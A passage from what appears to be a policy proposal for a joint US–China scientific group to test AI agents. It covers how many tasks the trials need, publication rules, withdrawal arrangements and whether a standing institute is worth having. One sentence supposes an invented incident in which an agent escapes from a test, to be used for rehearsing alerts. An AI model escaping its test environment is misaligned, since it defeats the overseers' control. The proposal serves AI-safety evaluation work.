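| 5–8 | AI agents use tools in a sealed environment | A shared way to record and score an agent's actions |
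| 9–12 | The teams repeat both tests on newer models | A revised document stating which methods still work |

The trials need enough tasks to reveal a real difference in methods. Suppose the models solve about 60 per cent of the tasks, and the group wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap between the teams. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and a separate random sample of tasks for each team, the number of tasks per team is

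n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share of tasks solved and d is the gap to detect. With p = 0.60 and d = 0.05, each team needs about 1,500 tasks. If both teams use the same tasks, the approximate number is

n = q(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where q is the share of tasks on which only one team's run succeeds. If q is 10 per cent, about 310 tasks are enough. Sharing the tasks would therefore reduce the work by almost four-fifths, and the teams could examine every task on which they disagreed.

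Alongside the trials, the group could rehearse an alert about an invented incident in which an agent escapes from a test. This would show what facts the other country needs without revealing a real security flaw. Chan suggested starting the official exchange with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents already public.

**Publication.** The group would publish its methods, scores and harmless transcripts in English and Chinese. If the teams disagreed, they would publish both interpretations with the data. Either government could take up to 60 days to request changes to a draft, a period borrowed from the Corson panel. Neither could block a paper on a subject the group had approved. The first year's mandate would exclude tests involving pathogens or real attacks on networks.

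If one government withdrew, its testers would finish the trial in progress where possible, and the remaining members would continue. Everyone would already have the software, tasks and results. An academy or university in the departing country could apply for the empty seats, though it might not get permission. The reserve would fund the secretariat for a year while members looked for a way to bring the government back.

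The group should also meet on its own schedule, separately from the trade officials who run the SI Dialogue. If the tariff truce broke down, a trial planned months earlier could still go ahead unless one government deliberately stopped it.

### What a standing institute would add

A standing institute would let researchers share an office for a year or two, where they could learn skills that seldom appear in papers and work on problems too large for a three-month trial. RAINS, IIASA's acid rain model, needed that kind of sustained work. But an institute would also need a charter, visas, a permanent budget and a lawful way for Chinese staff to use advanced chips. Long contact would also expose more know-how.

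An expert group is cheaper and faster to set up, but it could easily end up conducting careful trials on unimportant tasks while developers ignore it. The governments should therefore check after two years whether any developer or government tester uses the group's methods. The Group of Scientific Experts might have failed such a review in 1985, but its methods were still useful when treaty negotiators later needed them. AI test methods may become outdated sooner, so the governments would have less reason to keep waiting if the group had no users after two years.
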